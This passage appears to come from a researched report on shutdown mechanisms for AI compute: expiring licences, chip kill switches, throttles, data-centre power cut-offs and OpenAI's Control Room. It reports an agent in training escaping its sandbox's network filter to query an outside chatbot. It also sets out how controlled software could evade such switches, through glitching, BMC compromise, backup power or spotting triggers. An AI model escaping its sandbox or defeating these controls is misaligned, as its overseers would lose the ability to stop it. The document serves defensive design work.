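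Both original designs rely on network operators ending an attack before long. Xu and colleagues cite 2015 figures showing that less than 1% of network-flooding attacks lasted more than 24 hours. Tickets lasting two days would therefore outlast almost all such attacks, but would also let hostile software run for up to two days.

A compromise is to let the machine do less when tickets stop arriving. CIDER can start a "safe mode" program from locked storage, so that a lift, for example, keeps carrying passengers with its network connection off. The 2024 paper adds a similar mode to Lazarus, which raises availability under attack to 99.95% when time in that mode counts as uptime. For an interlock, such a mode is acceptable only if the reduced program is harmless, because anyone who can block the network can keep that program running without permission.

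### Restarting physical machines on schedule

Another group of designs restarts the controller regularly, whether or not anyone suspects an attack. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) aims to keep a physical plant safe even when attackers have taken over the computer that runs it. It relies on inertia, since a heavy or hot object changes speed or temperature much more slowly than a computer can change its commands. Abdi, Chen and colleagues published a restart-based design in 2018. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) cites that design along with two other schemes that use frequent resets, FIRED and YOLO.

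In such a design, clean code takes control after every restart and brings the plant well inside its safe range. It then sets a timer that the ordinary software cannot change, and hands over control. The timer has to satisfy

time until the next restart + restart time < time to reach the danger limit under the worst possible commands

Suppose a cold store is at −20 °C and its contents spoil above −10 °C. It warms by 0.1 °C a minute with the chillers off, so hostile software would need 100 minutes to spoil the contents. If a restart takes one minute, the next restart must begin within 99 minutes, and sooner in practice because the chillers need time to take effect. If the store is at −12 °C, the limit is 19 minutes, and the clean code should cool it further before handing over control.

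The worst case has to include everything the software can command. If the store also has defrosting heaters, it might warm five times as fast, which would cut the 99 minutes to 19. An attacker could steer a helicopter into the ground, so the time available there may be seconds or less, and the controller also has to restart very quickly.

The guarantee covers only harm that builds up slowly. Software may need less than a second to send a stolen file or a damaging command over a network, and no practical restart interval is short enough to prevent that. Restarts limit how long an attack can continue, but not what it achieves before the next restart. They also don't affect programs that the attacker has already installed on other machines.

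### What the owner still has to trust

The software must not be able to alter the timer's clock or power supply. If it can halve the clock's speed, a two-hour ticket lasts four hours. Both CIDER and Lazarus assume that the hardware works as specified. That is a strong assumption for a timer inside TrustZone, because attacks that manipulate voltage and clock settings have already broken TrustZone on phones. CIDER's separate board is the better model for an interlock, if it has its own power supply.

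CIDER's board sends a reset signal when its timer reaches zero, so if the timer's clock stopped, the signal would never come. A safer timer would send steady pulses to charge a capacitor that holds a relay closed. If the clock stops or the output sticks, the pulses end, the capacitor drains and the relay opens.

Anyone with the server's signing key can keep every machine running. Xu et al. and Huber et al. assume that the server is secure. That assumption fails if the controlled system can log in to the server or administers the network around it, so the signing key should be kept on equipment that the controlled system cannot reach. The key the timer uses to check tickets also needs protection, because software that replaced it with its own could sign tickets the timer would accept. CIDER prevents this by blocking changes to the key until the next reset.

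The start-up code, which decides what runs next, is large. CIDER's device code has about 23,000 lines, including hardware drivers and a small networking program. Xu and colleagues run the core before any untrusted program can interfere and have it reject any input without a valid signature, rather than trying to make all of the code free of bugs. They trust the networking program no more than ordinary software. An interlock that only has to cut the power can leave out nearly all of this code because it does not need to download or repair anything.

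The hardest thing to secure is the judgement of whoever signs the renewal. CIDER's server decides whether to renew permission by checking the device's identity and a digital fingerprint of its software. Like a signature on firmware, a matching fingerprint does not show that the program is safe. Huber and colleagues note that an attacker may also take control by changing data that the fingerprint does not cover, and they leave detecting attacks to other research. If the approved program is itself the adversary, its fingerprint will always match, and a clean restart will load it again.

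People cannot review every renewal request, because a thousand machines that renew every hour send 24,000 a day. A server therefore has to sign the renewal tickets automatically. The machines then keep running if the owner does nothing, because the server goes on signing until someone tells it to stop. One way to make the machines stop by default again is to have the server's own permission expire each day unless a person renews it. If nobody renewed it, the machines would stop within a day plus the lifetime of their last tickets.

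### Keeping a machine off

A reset stops whatever a machine is doing, but the machine then starts again. CIDER, Lazarus and the TPM timer all work this way because they are meant to return a device to service. Huber and colleagues count switching a device off as an attack, since nobody could then repair it remotely, and Lazarus prevents ordinary software from switching it off. An interlock is meant to keep the machine stopped, so restarting the same software a few seconds later would defeat it.

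The timer can keep the machine off by opening a hardwired trip loop when permission expires. Only a person at the start button can then restart the machine, so neither the start-up code nor the management controller can bring it back, even if a valid ticket arrives later. But someone has to visit every machine after a long network failure, which CIDER's designers wanted to avoid. An owner could instead allow a remote restart with a separate key, but whoever obtained that key could switch the machine back on.

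## Off-switches built into AI chips

An expiring permission could also control the chips that train and run AI models. Several published designs, all of them proposals or simulations, put the check inside the chip or right beside it, so that a chip without permission stops or slows down wherever it is. The nearest product is probably Intel On Demand, which uses a licence to switch on features of a processor. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) relates that product to a proposal under which a GPU would drop to 1% of its performance when its licence expired. Ansari rates off-switches embedded in AI chips as technically plausible but says there are no working prototypes.

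Most designers of these off-switches were planning for smugglers, thieves or hostile governments, who have physical access to the chip and can use tools that software running on it lacks. Software on a properly licensed chip poses a different problem, because it already has permission to run and keeps it until someone stops renewing the licence.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across an AI chip. Each block controls a minor but necessary piece of logic, such as an adder or a switch that routes data, and works as follows:

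1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and its piece of logic does not work.
2. The block generates a 128-bit nonce from electrical noise in a small ring of logic gates.
3. The chip sends out the nonce, and an authoriser elsewhere signs a licence for it.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring. If the licence is valid, the block raises its allowance.
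5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the logic stops again.

As in CIDER, untrusted software can carry the messages.

A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them in the circuit that checks signatures. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre AI chip, has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would take up

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.005

or 0.5% of the chip. Old licences would be useless. Suppose a million such chips used two licences per block each day for five years. The authoriser would sign about 3.7 × 10¹³ licences, and the chance that a new nonce matched any earlier one would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

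To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic they control. The protection works only if blocks guard every useful path through the chip, so Petrie recommends auditing the physical layout. The nonces also create an outgoing data channel, which may worry owners of data centres that have no outside connection. Petrie estimates that each renewal would require about 10 kilobytes of nonce data. At 16 bytes per nonce, that is enough for several hundred blocks, while 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes.

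The blocks stop only the AI chip. The ordinary processor in the same server could go on running programs and using the network.

### Licences checked by firmware

An earlier proposal needs no new hardware. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, puts the whole check in the chip's firmware, which a manufacturer could deliver as an update to chips it has already sold. Each licence names one chip, has a higher number than any licence the chip has used before, and allows a certain number of clock cycles. The example licence allows 10¹⁵. At 1.41 gigahertz, the speed of Nvidia's older A100, it would last

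10¹⁵ / (1.41 × 10⁹) ≈ 709,000 seconds

or about eight days of continuous use. Slowing the clock would make the licence last longer but would not yield any extra computing, which is an advantage over a timer that counts seconds. On the other hand, an idle chip keeps its allowance for later.

Petrie guessed that a first version would take three months to develop and a more robust one six. The design needs a start-up check that accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer, protection against reinstalling older versions, and secure memory for recording used licences. Public documentation suggests that the H100 has all three. But a single faulty firmware release could defeat the scheme, because a chip that is never updated can keep running that release indefinitely. Petrie also leaves open how the firmware would halt the chip and how to prevent someone from disabling that mechanism.

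*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes building a hardened security module into every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless the chip's firmware and licence were both valid and up to date. CNAS notes that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the necessary features. Commercial versions of these features are not usually built to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware, and CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to close the gap.

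### A switch that waits for a trigger

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) describes an off-switch triggered by the arrival of a message, unlike a licence, which stops the chip when a message fails to arrive. Forzani, a student at Princeton, wrote the switch in a hardware description language and tested it on two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. No manufacturer has put it in a chip.

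A trusted monitor outside the GPU sends a 64-byte trigger. The switch uses a connection hidden from the operating system and the AI model to read the data that the GPU writes to memory. When a trigger appears in that data, the switch checks it with a secret key stored on the chip and rejects it if it repeats an earlier one. If the trigger passes, the switch disables or slows the GPU. The check takes about 1,376 clock cycles, roughly a microsecond at 1.41 gigahertz, and the circuit would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area.

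Delivering the trigger to the switch is harder than checking it. Forzani hid triggers in natural-language sentences so that the GPU would have to run a full language model to decode them. But a statistical test could detect these sentences because they were unusual, and the decoding program also ran in a recognisable way. The trigger has to pass through the system it is supposed to stop, and that system may be able to detect it before it reaches the switch.

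Forzani's switch trips only when it receives a trigger (energise to trip), so if the trigger goes missing, the GPU keeps running. An interlock against hostile software should instead trip when an expected signal goes missing, as CIDER does.

### Slowing the chip instead of stopping it

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) propose limiting how fast a GPU can run an AI model. They used a detailed simulation of an A100 to test limits on two kinds of fast memory inside the chip: the L2 cache, which all the cores share, and the "shared memory" within each core.

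A language model reads the whole prompt and then writes its answer piece by piece, and these two phases place different demands on the chip. The table shows how much each phase slowed when the simulated chip had one eighth of the usual amount of a resource, or eight times the usual delay.

| Limit | Loss while reading the prompt | Loss while writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
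| Slower L2 cache | 3% | 80% |
| Less data per second from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% |
| Less access to shared memory | 63% | 17% |

No single limit greatly slowed both phases, so a practical throttle would need at least two. Two limits that each halve the speed would leave a quarter of it if their effects were independent. Most pairs left more than that, because once one limit slows the model, a second often slows it only a little more.

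The circuits would be small, with at most about 11,000 one-bit storage cells for each limit. The shared-memory limit, which Malek (2026) had developed for another Princeton thesis, *The AI Kill Switch*, needs no extra storage cells. The slowest limit took about 80,000 cycles to reach its full effect. That is 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed, although the paper gives 50 milliseconds.

Ma and Forzani prefer throttling because nobody can yet reliably tell whether a model is dangerous, and a full shutdown also stops everything else on the chip. In their simulations, the limits slowed other kinds of program far less than language models, with one exception for the shared-memory limit. A throttle gives investigators time, since a model that has lost 80% of its speed needs five days for a day's work. But it does not put the machine into a safe state, because the slowed model can still send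 a damaging command.

### A separate processor beside the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design that keeps the check on a separate processor from the AI chip. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold both the chip and this small "guarantee processor", which would sit between the chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor could prove facts about the chip's work to outsiders, or enforce rules such as an expiring licence.

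For stronger guarantees, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) recommends a design in which data and instructions can reach the AI chip only through a component called an interlock. The guarantee processor then does not have to rely on what the AI chip reports about itself. A modified network card could serve as the interlock and would be easier to add to existing machines, but it would monitor only the traffic that passes through it.

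Petrie and Aarne also consider using the server's management controller, which is easy to replace. They warn that an attacker could falsify its readings more easily because it is not on the main data path. PMFault gives another reason for caution, because it used weaknesses in a management controller to reach the voltage regulator from software.

Someone must be able to update the guarantee processor's rules, which creates a command path. Petrie and Aarne propose that the processor accept an update only if enough of the designated parties have signed it. Licences could also specify a minimum version, so that a chip would eventually stop working if its owner refused an update. They suggest a fallback set of rules that nobody can revoke, which would let the chip keep working at reduced speed, but concede that nobody could fix a flaw in those rules without the user's cooperation.

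The flexible-guarantee designs are mostly on paper. Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype, which measures a chip's power use.

### What each switch shares with its chip

All these designs depend on software having no path to the switch. Ma and Forzani explicitly assume that an AI model may run any code and interact with the operating system, but that the throttle has no interface visible to software and nobody can alter the circuits. A manufacturer would have to ensure this in every product, including its testing and repair functions. The table compares what the designs specify.

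| Design | Status | Power supply and clock | Memory and firmware | Protection against faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security blocks | Proposal | On the AI chip, with no separate supply or clock specified | Own allowance and wired-in key, no firmware | Many blocks, random timing, glitch detectors |
| Firmware licence | Proposal | The AI chip's own | The AI chip's own | Comparison of several clocks or meters |
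| Security module | Proposal | On the AI chip | Checks the chip's firmware | Needs further hardening |
| Triggered switch | Simulated hardware | On the GPU | Own key and counter, but triggers arrive through the GPU's memory traffic | The abstract lists no fault tests |
| Throttle | Simulation | Inside the GPU's memory system | No software interface, by assumption | Assumes unaltered hardware |
| Guarantee processor | Proposal | Own protected clock and, in one version, own power | Own firmware, which authorised parties can update | Glitch protection, possibly voting |

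The power supply and clock matter because software has already made GPUs miscalculate by changing their voltage and clock speed. Petrie argues that glitching a single security mechanism is unreliable and that an attacker would have to glitch thousands of separate circuits. The strength of this argument depends on how independent the blocks are. Suppose that ten blocks all have to fail together, and that each fails in 1.4% of attempts, the success rate that Liu and colleagues cite for glitching. If the failures are independent, all ten fail in

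0.014¹⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁹

of attempts, which is practically never. If one disturbance affects all ten in the same way, the figure is still 1.4%. Blocks on one chip would normally share a supply, so the true figure could be anywhere between these two.

Petrie proposes having the blocks make their checks at random times, so that one disturbance does not affect them all at the same step. The blocks could also contain glitch detectors that stop the chip by resetting the allowance when they detect a disturbance. Nobody has tested either measure in a chip with thousands of blocks.

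Rowhammer is less of a concern for the blocks because they keep their key in wiring and their allowance in their own circuits, not in DRAM. The firmware licence is more exposed because it shares so much with the chip it controls. Ansari compares three ways to measure how much computing a chip has done, and considers reusing a GPU's performance counters the weakest against an adversary. Engineers built those counters for debugging, and firmware interfaces can access them.

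A throttle could have the same weakness if it reused a GPU's existing frequency controls, because software normally operates them. Ma and Forzani mention that these controls could also slow a model, although they prefer the memory limits because a slower clock affects every program. A throttle that used the frequency controls would need a limit that software could not override.

The flexible-guarantee designs come closest to independence. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo, calls for a clock with its own tamper protection and a power source that does not rely on the outside supply. One option is a drastic form of de-energise-to-trip design, in which a circuit destroys the chip if this power source fails.

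*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives a commercial reason to put the checking on separate hardware. If the AI chip also does the checking, a manufacturer that wants to improve the security may have to delay or replace the whole chip. Separate hardware can specialise in security, and its makers can keep it slow and simple.

### If someone breaks the signature scheme

An off-switch that shares nothing with its chip still depends on cryptography to authenticate the messages it receives. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant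 to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to new cryptography by the first half of 2027.

Petrie's main design relies on ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme. The announcement leaves open whether ECDSA is affected, though quantum computers may eventually break it anyway. Anyone who could forge ECDSA signatures could answer every nonce with a valid licence, and all 10,000 blocks on a chip would accept the forgeries. Adding more blocks of the same kind would not help, because they would have the same weakness.

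The signature scheme in the security blocks is a circuit, so it cannot be replaced with a software update, as a website's can. The public key is also fixed, because it is in mask ROM, a memory whose contents are set when the chip is made. Replacing either means making new chips and waiting for them to displace the old ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all leading AI chips would take one to four years, and that the older generation would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. By these estimates, replacement would take 3.7 to 7.9 years in total.

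The key is permanent so that software cannot substitute its own, but this also prevents repairs. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. The agency also wants operators to build systems that can change algorithms easily, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

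| Design | How it recognises a valid message | Can the owner or maker change this later? |
|---|---|---|
| Security blocks | ECDSA signature, with the public key in mask ROM | No |
| Firmware licence | Public-key signature, scheme not named | Yes, with signed firmware |
| Security module | Licence key, scheme not named | Not specified |
| Triggered switch | ChaCha20-Poly1305, with a secret key on the chip | Not specified |
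| Throttle | Left to other designs, such as the security blocks | Depends on the design |
| Guarantee processor | Public-key signature, ideally quantum-secure | Partly, with signed updates |

A firmware update can replace the signature scheme, but the chip must still check that update. On the H100, the checks start with keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at the factory. An attacker who broke the scheme used for the first check could forge the update itself. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the guarantee processor to use quantum-secure cryptography for its updates too.

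Forzani's switch uses ChaCha20-Poly1305, in which the sender and the chip share one secret key. A weakness in public-key signatures would not necessarily affect the switch, but anyone who extracted the key could produce valid triggers. The same kind of trigger toggles the switch, so someone with the key might also be able to undo a shutdown. Where security blocks store secrets, Petrie suggests giving each block a different secret.

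To guard against broken cryptography, Petrie mainly proposes mixing several kinds of block on one chip, some with quantum-resistant signatures, some with shared keys and some with no cryptography at all. The chip would stay locked as long as enough of the blocks resisted attack. A block without cryptography would store 10,000 random bits, with a copy at the authoriser, and each licence would have to supply the values of 50 bits the block had picked at random. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. That would take around 2²⁵ (34 million) attempts, or about a year at one attempt a second, which is modest protection but would hold even if the cryptography were broken.

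A mixture is also safer than relying on one newer scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* (July 2026) reports that the company's model Claude found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use. Quantum-resistant blocks may also be larger than ECDSA blocks, and Petrie gives no transistor count for them. If each needed ten times as many transistors, 10,000 would fill 5% of an H100, but 1,000 would fill only 0.5%.

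### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, whose chips most of these designs would modify, opposes them all. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches, which "create single points of failure" that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. It calls a hardwired switch a permanent flaw beyond the user's control. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

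Nvidia has a commercial interest, since customers may avoid chips that another party can turn off. The objection still has merit, and the risks depend on the design. A thief with the signing key for Petrie's blocks could unlock chips, but could not stop those that still received valid licences. All the chips would stop only if every copy of the key were lost or the network failed for longer than the licences lasted. With Forzani's switch, a thief with the right secret key could turn a GPU off.

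Petrie's safeguards against these risks include backup copies of the key in different places, separate keys for different batches of chips, and licences that last for days. The strongest safeguard is to divide the authority to sign licences among several key holders. If any two of three holders can sign a licence, a thief needs two keys, and licensing can continue if one key is lost. If all three must sign, a thief needs all three keys, but any one holder can stop every chip by refusing to sign. Dividing the keys does not help if the signature scheme itself is broken, because a forger then needs no keys.

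With thousands of blocks, no single circuit failure can defeat the switch, but each extra block could also stop the chip by mistake. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly locking its logic during the chip's life, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have about a 1% chance of at least one doing so. Petrie accepts that flawed blocks could prevent legitimate use, but expects ordinary chip testing to keep the risk low.

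The flexible-guarantee designs are more open to Nvidia's criticism. Ansari also describes a lone guarantee processor as a single point of failure. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority, but say one compromised processor might still sabotage the chip.

Nvidia says a kill switch could endanger equipment such as medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. CNAS would limit licensing mainly to data-centre AI chips, which would leave most such equipment unaffected. A throttle would also do less harm than a full stop if triggered wrongly. Neither measure settles who should have the authority to disable chips. Many governments would refuse to depend on chips that a foreign authority could disable, and Ansari notes that proposals to share this authority among countries exist only in outline.

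## Cutting power to AI servers

Chip-level off-switches are mostly proposals, but every AI server already depends on a power cable and cannot run any program without electricity. However, many off commands pass through software before they reach a switch, and much of the equipment in a data centre is there to keep the power on.

### From the grid to the chip

*Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the typical layout of a large data centre. A transformer changes the grid's voltage, and the power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries take over as soon as the grid fails. Power distribution units divide the power among the cabinets, and power supplies at the servers convert it to the direct current that chips use. Most sites also have diesel generators for longer failures and switchgear, a set of large circuit breakers that connects the building to its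 power sources.

Each stage offers at least one place to break the circuit, with or without software:

| Stage | Off command through software | Off command without software |
|---|---|---|
| Utility feed | The utility's control room opens a switch remotely | A utility worker opens a switch by hand |
| Generators and batteries | A network command tells the unit to shut down | A wired stop button, if the wire bypasses the unit's firmware |
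| Switchgear | A building management program opens motorised breakers | A wired trip coil, or the breaker's own handle |
| Rack distribution | A network command switches off individual outlets | Someone opens a small breaker |
| Server power supply | The BMC tells the supply to switch off | Someone pulls out the cable |

The power button on the front of a server counts as a software control, because it normally sends a request to firmware instead of breaking the circuit.

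Large data centres usually have two complete power paths, so that the servers keep running if one fails. An off command therefore has to disconnect both. Lowering the voltage is not enough to turn the servers off. When Ji and colleagues suddenly reduced the supply to a room with about 100 GPUs from about 225 volts to 195, the room's power use changed by only about 1%. Power is voltage multiplied by current, so the equipment compensated by drawing about 15% more current.

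Operators increasingly manage these stages together with the computing. NVIDIA (2026) explains that its Vera Rubin NVL72, a liquid-cooled system for AI, needs compute, power and cooling to operate together, and presents its Mission Control software as a way to coordinate them. Coordination helps when a cooling pipe leaks, but an AI system that could log in to such software might be able to send commands to its own power supply.

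### Remote power-off and the MegaRAC flaw

An operator who switches off a server from a desk normally does so through its BMC. Eclypsium, a hardware security company, notes that a BMC has its own power, firmware, memory and network connection. The command works as follows:

1. The operator's program sends it over the management network.
2. The BMC's firmware checks whether the sender may give it.
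3. The firmware changes a signal to the server's power supply.
4. The supply stops feeding the main processor and the GPUs, but keeps feeding the BMC so that someone can switch the server on again later.

Only the last step happens outside the BMC's firmware. Whoever controls that firmware could ignore the command, report that the server is off when it is running, or switch it back on. The BMC is a separate computer, but it is not as independent as an interlock needs to be, since PMFault reached a BMC from software on the main processor.

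American Megatrends (AMI) makes MegaRAC, BMC software that several server manufacturers build into their machines. In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw that lets a remote attacker get past MegaRAC's login check and take full administrative control. Eclypsium warns in *A Historic First* that an attacker could also make servers reboot endlessly, which operators could stop only by physically intervening.

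NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*, the US government's record of the flaw, lists MegaRAC 12 versions before 12.7 and MegaRAC 13 versions before 13.5 as affected. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw in servers from HPE, Asus and ASRockRack and expected to find more. Its *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* reports that a search found roughly 1,000 potentially vulnerable systems exposed on the public internet. That number is small, but it excludes servers that an attacker could reach only from inside a company's network.

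AMI released patches on 11 March 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), HPE and Lenovo had already issued updates that included the fix, and nobody had evidence of real attacks at the time. Each manufacturer had to adapt the patch for its own products, and owners had to take their servers out of service to install it. On 25 June, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using. It was the first BMC flaw CISA had listed there. US federal agencies had until 16 July to fix it or stop using the product.

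The patch closes one flaw but does not change the route that a power-off command takes. In a US government-backed security notice about another MegaRAC flaw, Koo writes that a BMC can reboot, power off and reinstall the machine, among other things, and advises owners to let only trusted computers connect to the BMC's network. This protects the BMC from outsiders but does less against an adversary that already controls the server and may have another way to reach the BMC.

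### Emergency power-off buttons and manual breakers

Many server rooms have an emergency power-off button near the exit, for use in a fire or when someone gets an electric shock. In a hardwired version, wires lead from the button to coils in the circuit breakers, and pressing the button opens the breakers in a fraction of a second. The signal does not pass through a server, a BMC or a network.

The type of coil determines what happens if a wire breaks. A shunt trip opens the breaker when current flows through its coil (energise to trip). If a wire breaks, the button does nothing, and nobody may notice until an emergency. An undervoltage release opens the breaker when its coil loses current (de-energise to trip), so a broken wire shuts the room down. Data-centre owners have good reason to prefer shunt trips, because with an undervoltage release a loose connection could stop every server in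 the room. An interlock against hostile software should use the undervoltage release. The same loop of wire can then include other contacts, such as a temperature switch or a relay that opens when a timer runs out, and any of them can stop the servers.

The button must also disconnect the batteries. If it only opens a breaker between the grid and the UPS, the UPS will keep the servers running, as it would in a power failure. Many UPSs have an input for an emergency button, but the unit's own firmware may read that input, in which case the shutdown depends on software. A breaker between the UPS and the racks avoids this problem because opening it disconnects the servers from the batteries.

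A manually opened breaker is simpler still. Someone moves a handle and the contacts separate, with no coil or control wire that could fail. If the breaker has a motor that can close it remotely, staff need to lock the handle in the open position, as electricians do before they work on a circuit. But someone has to be in the building, know which breakers feed the servers, and open those on both power paths, which could take several minutes.

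In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local switch is probably trivial to make: "You literally unplug a cable." He doubts that companies would want to use one, because a shutdown costs them money and gives competitors an advantage.

### When the grid fails and the servers keep running

If the utility disconnects a data centre, the site's backup equipment responds as it would to a power failure. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. They conclude that cutting grid power is at best a weak backstop.

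Virginia has had at least two events of this kind. According to the blog MishTalk, which was relaying a news report, about 70 data centres left the grid in July 2024 when a high-voltage line failed, and about 40 switched to backup power simultaneously in February 2025. The 40 had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes, and they disconnected without being ordered to. PJ Media (2026) explains that data centres have sensors that detect disturbances on the grid and switch the site to its own supply.

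The regional grid operator worried about these events because so much demand disappeared at once. An official there asked what would happen if 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts dropped off the grid at the same time. ZURB, a design company, describes a similar-sized event near Washington, when 3,100 megawatts of data-centre demand moved to backup within about 30 seconds. The same events show that losing grid power does not stop the servers, which matters to anyone who wants to stop a rogue system.

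Batteries usually last for minutes, but generators run for as long as they have fuel:

running time = fuel in the tank / fuel burned per hour

If the generators had 10,000 litres of fuel and burned 250 litres an hour (both invented figures), they could run the servers for 40 hours, or longer if a supplier kept delivering fuel. To shut the servers down sooner, someone has to stop the generators or open a breaker between the generators and the servers.

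Some sites barely depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 planned projects that would use on-site power as their main supply, with a combined capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts. One small off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July 2026 and switched to diesel generators. A utility cannot shut down such a site by disconnecting it from the grid, so the cut-off has to be inside the site.

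### Workloads that disturb the power supply

Software can also affect the power supply without sending it a command, because a GPU uses more power when it works harder. In the Bit2Watt study, Ji and colleagues asked whether a cloud customer could disturb the local electricity supply by making many GPUs vary their work together. The customer would not need special privileges or have to break into any power equipment.

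Their small laboratory test used six GPUs in three workstations, along with water heaters, light bulbs, a battery and equipment that imitated solar panels and the grid, and drew about 8 kilowatts in total. The varying workload distorted the current and raised the voltage ripple inside the UPS from 0.45% to 2.82%, above the recommended limit. The workstations' power supplies absorbed much of the fastest variation before it reached the UPS.

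In a simulation of 1,000 GPUs on a 1-megawatt local grid that got 90% of its power from sources such as solar panels, the current became badly distorted, and the oscillations grew instead of dying away. In another simulation, of the European transmission network, a local disturbance led to the loss of about 81% of the load. The 1,000-GPU model assumed that all the GPUs varied their power in perfect step. The Next Web's *A cloud tenant could rattle the power grid* (2026) notes that nobody has shown how to do this with a real fleet of cloud GPUs, and that the researchers did not attack a live system. But changes in GPU power use do affect the grid, and Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia warned in 2025 that power swings from large training jobs could damage grid equipment.

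For an interlock, it matters whether equipment fails with the power on or off. Ji and colleagues calculate that, at one common setting, a protective relay would trip about two seconds after the current doubled, disconnecting the GPU servers and ending their work. Software that disturbed its power supply this way would therefore turn off its own machines, and nothing in the study suggests that it could hold a breaker closed.

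An indirect risk remains, because a disturbance on the grid side could make the site switch to backup power, which would keep the servers running. Ji and colleagues recommend smoothing variations in power with batteries, large capacitors and filters, and monitoring the workloads. In their tests, sensors that directly measured the electrical side detected the attack much better than a data centre's routine power readings did.

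### OpenAI's 35-second halt

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping its models during research. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. The system tracks training, evaluation and data-processing jobs that run models, and works with other software that looks for misbehaviour.

The halt command travels entirely through software. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a monitoring model that reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training and can raise an alarm or pause the job on its own. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job asks for more output, the program that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. The delay of up to 35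 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. A timer that needs regular renewal has a similar delay, because work can continue until the current ticket expires.

Control Room also blocks output by default, which is the software equivalent of de-energise to trip. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the jobs that depend on it get no more output until it is working again. Control Room already covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models.

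Refusal by default still depends on the program that checks the permission. An agent confined to a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted software, cannot change the checking program unless it escapes. An adversary with full control of the servers might be able to change it, and the servers would still have power. Control Room also stops only the model's output, so a program that the model has already started elsewhere could keep running. A hardwired cut-off does not share these weaknesses, so it would be a useful second barrier.

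The 35 seconds also start only when a person or an automated system orders the job to stop. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an agent in training used a gap in its sandbox's network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert came about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the employee had ordered a 35-second halt as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the agent would still have been online for more than 15 minutes.

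### Who can order a shutdown

Colgan and colleagues place cutting the power last on a ladder of six responses, because it is the least precise and the most expensive. Each response can fail for a different reason:

| Response | Who would carry it out | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or the company using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
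| 2. Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or is compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet and data-centre companies | One missed connection is enough to keep it online |
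| 6. Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

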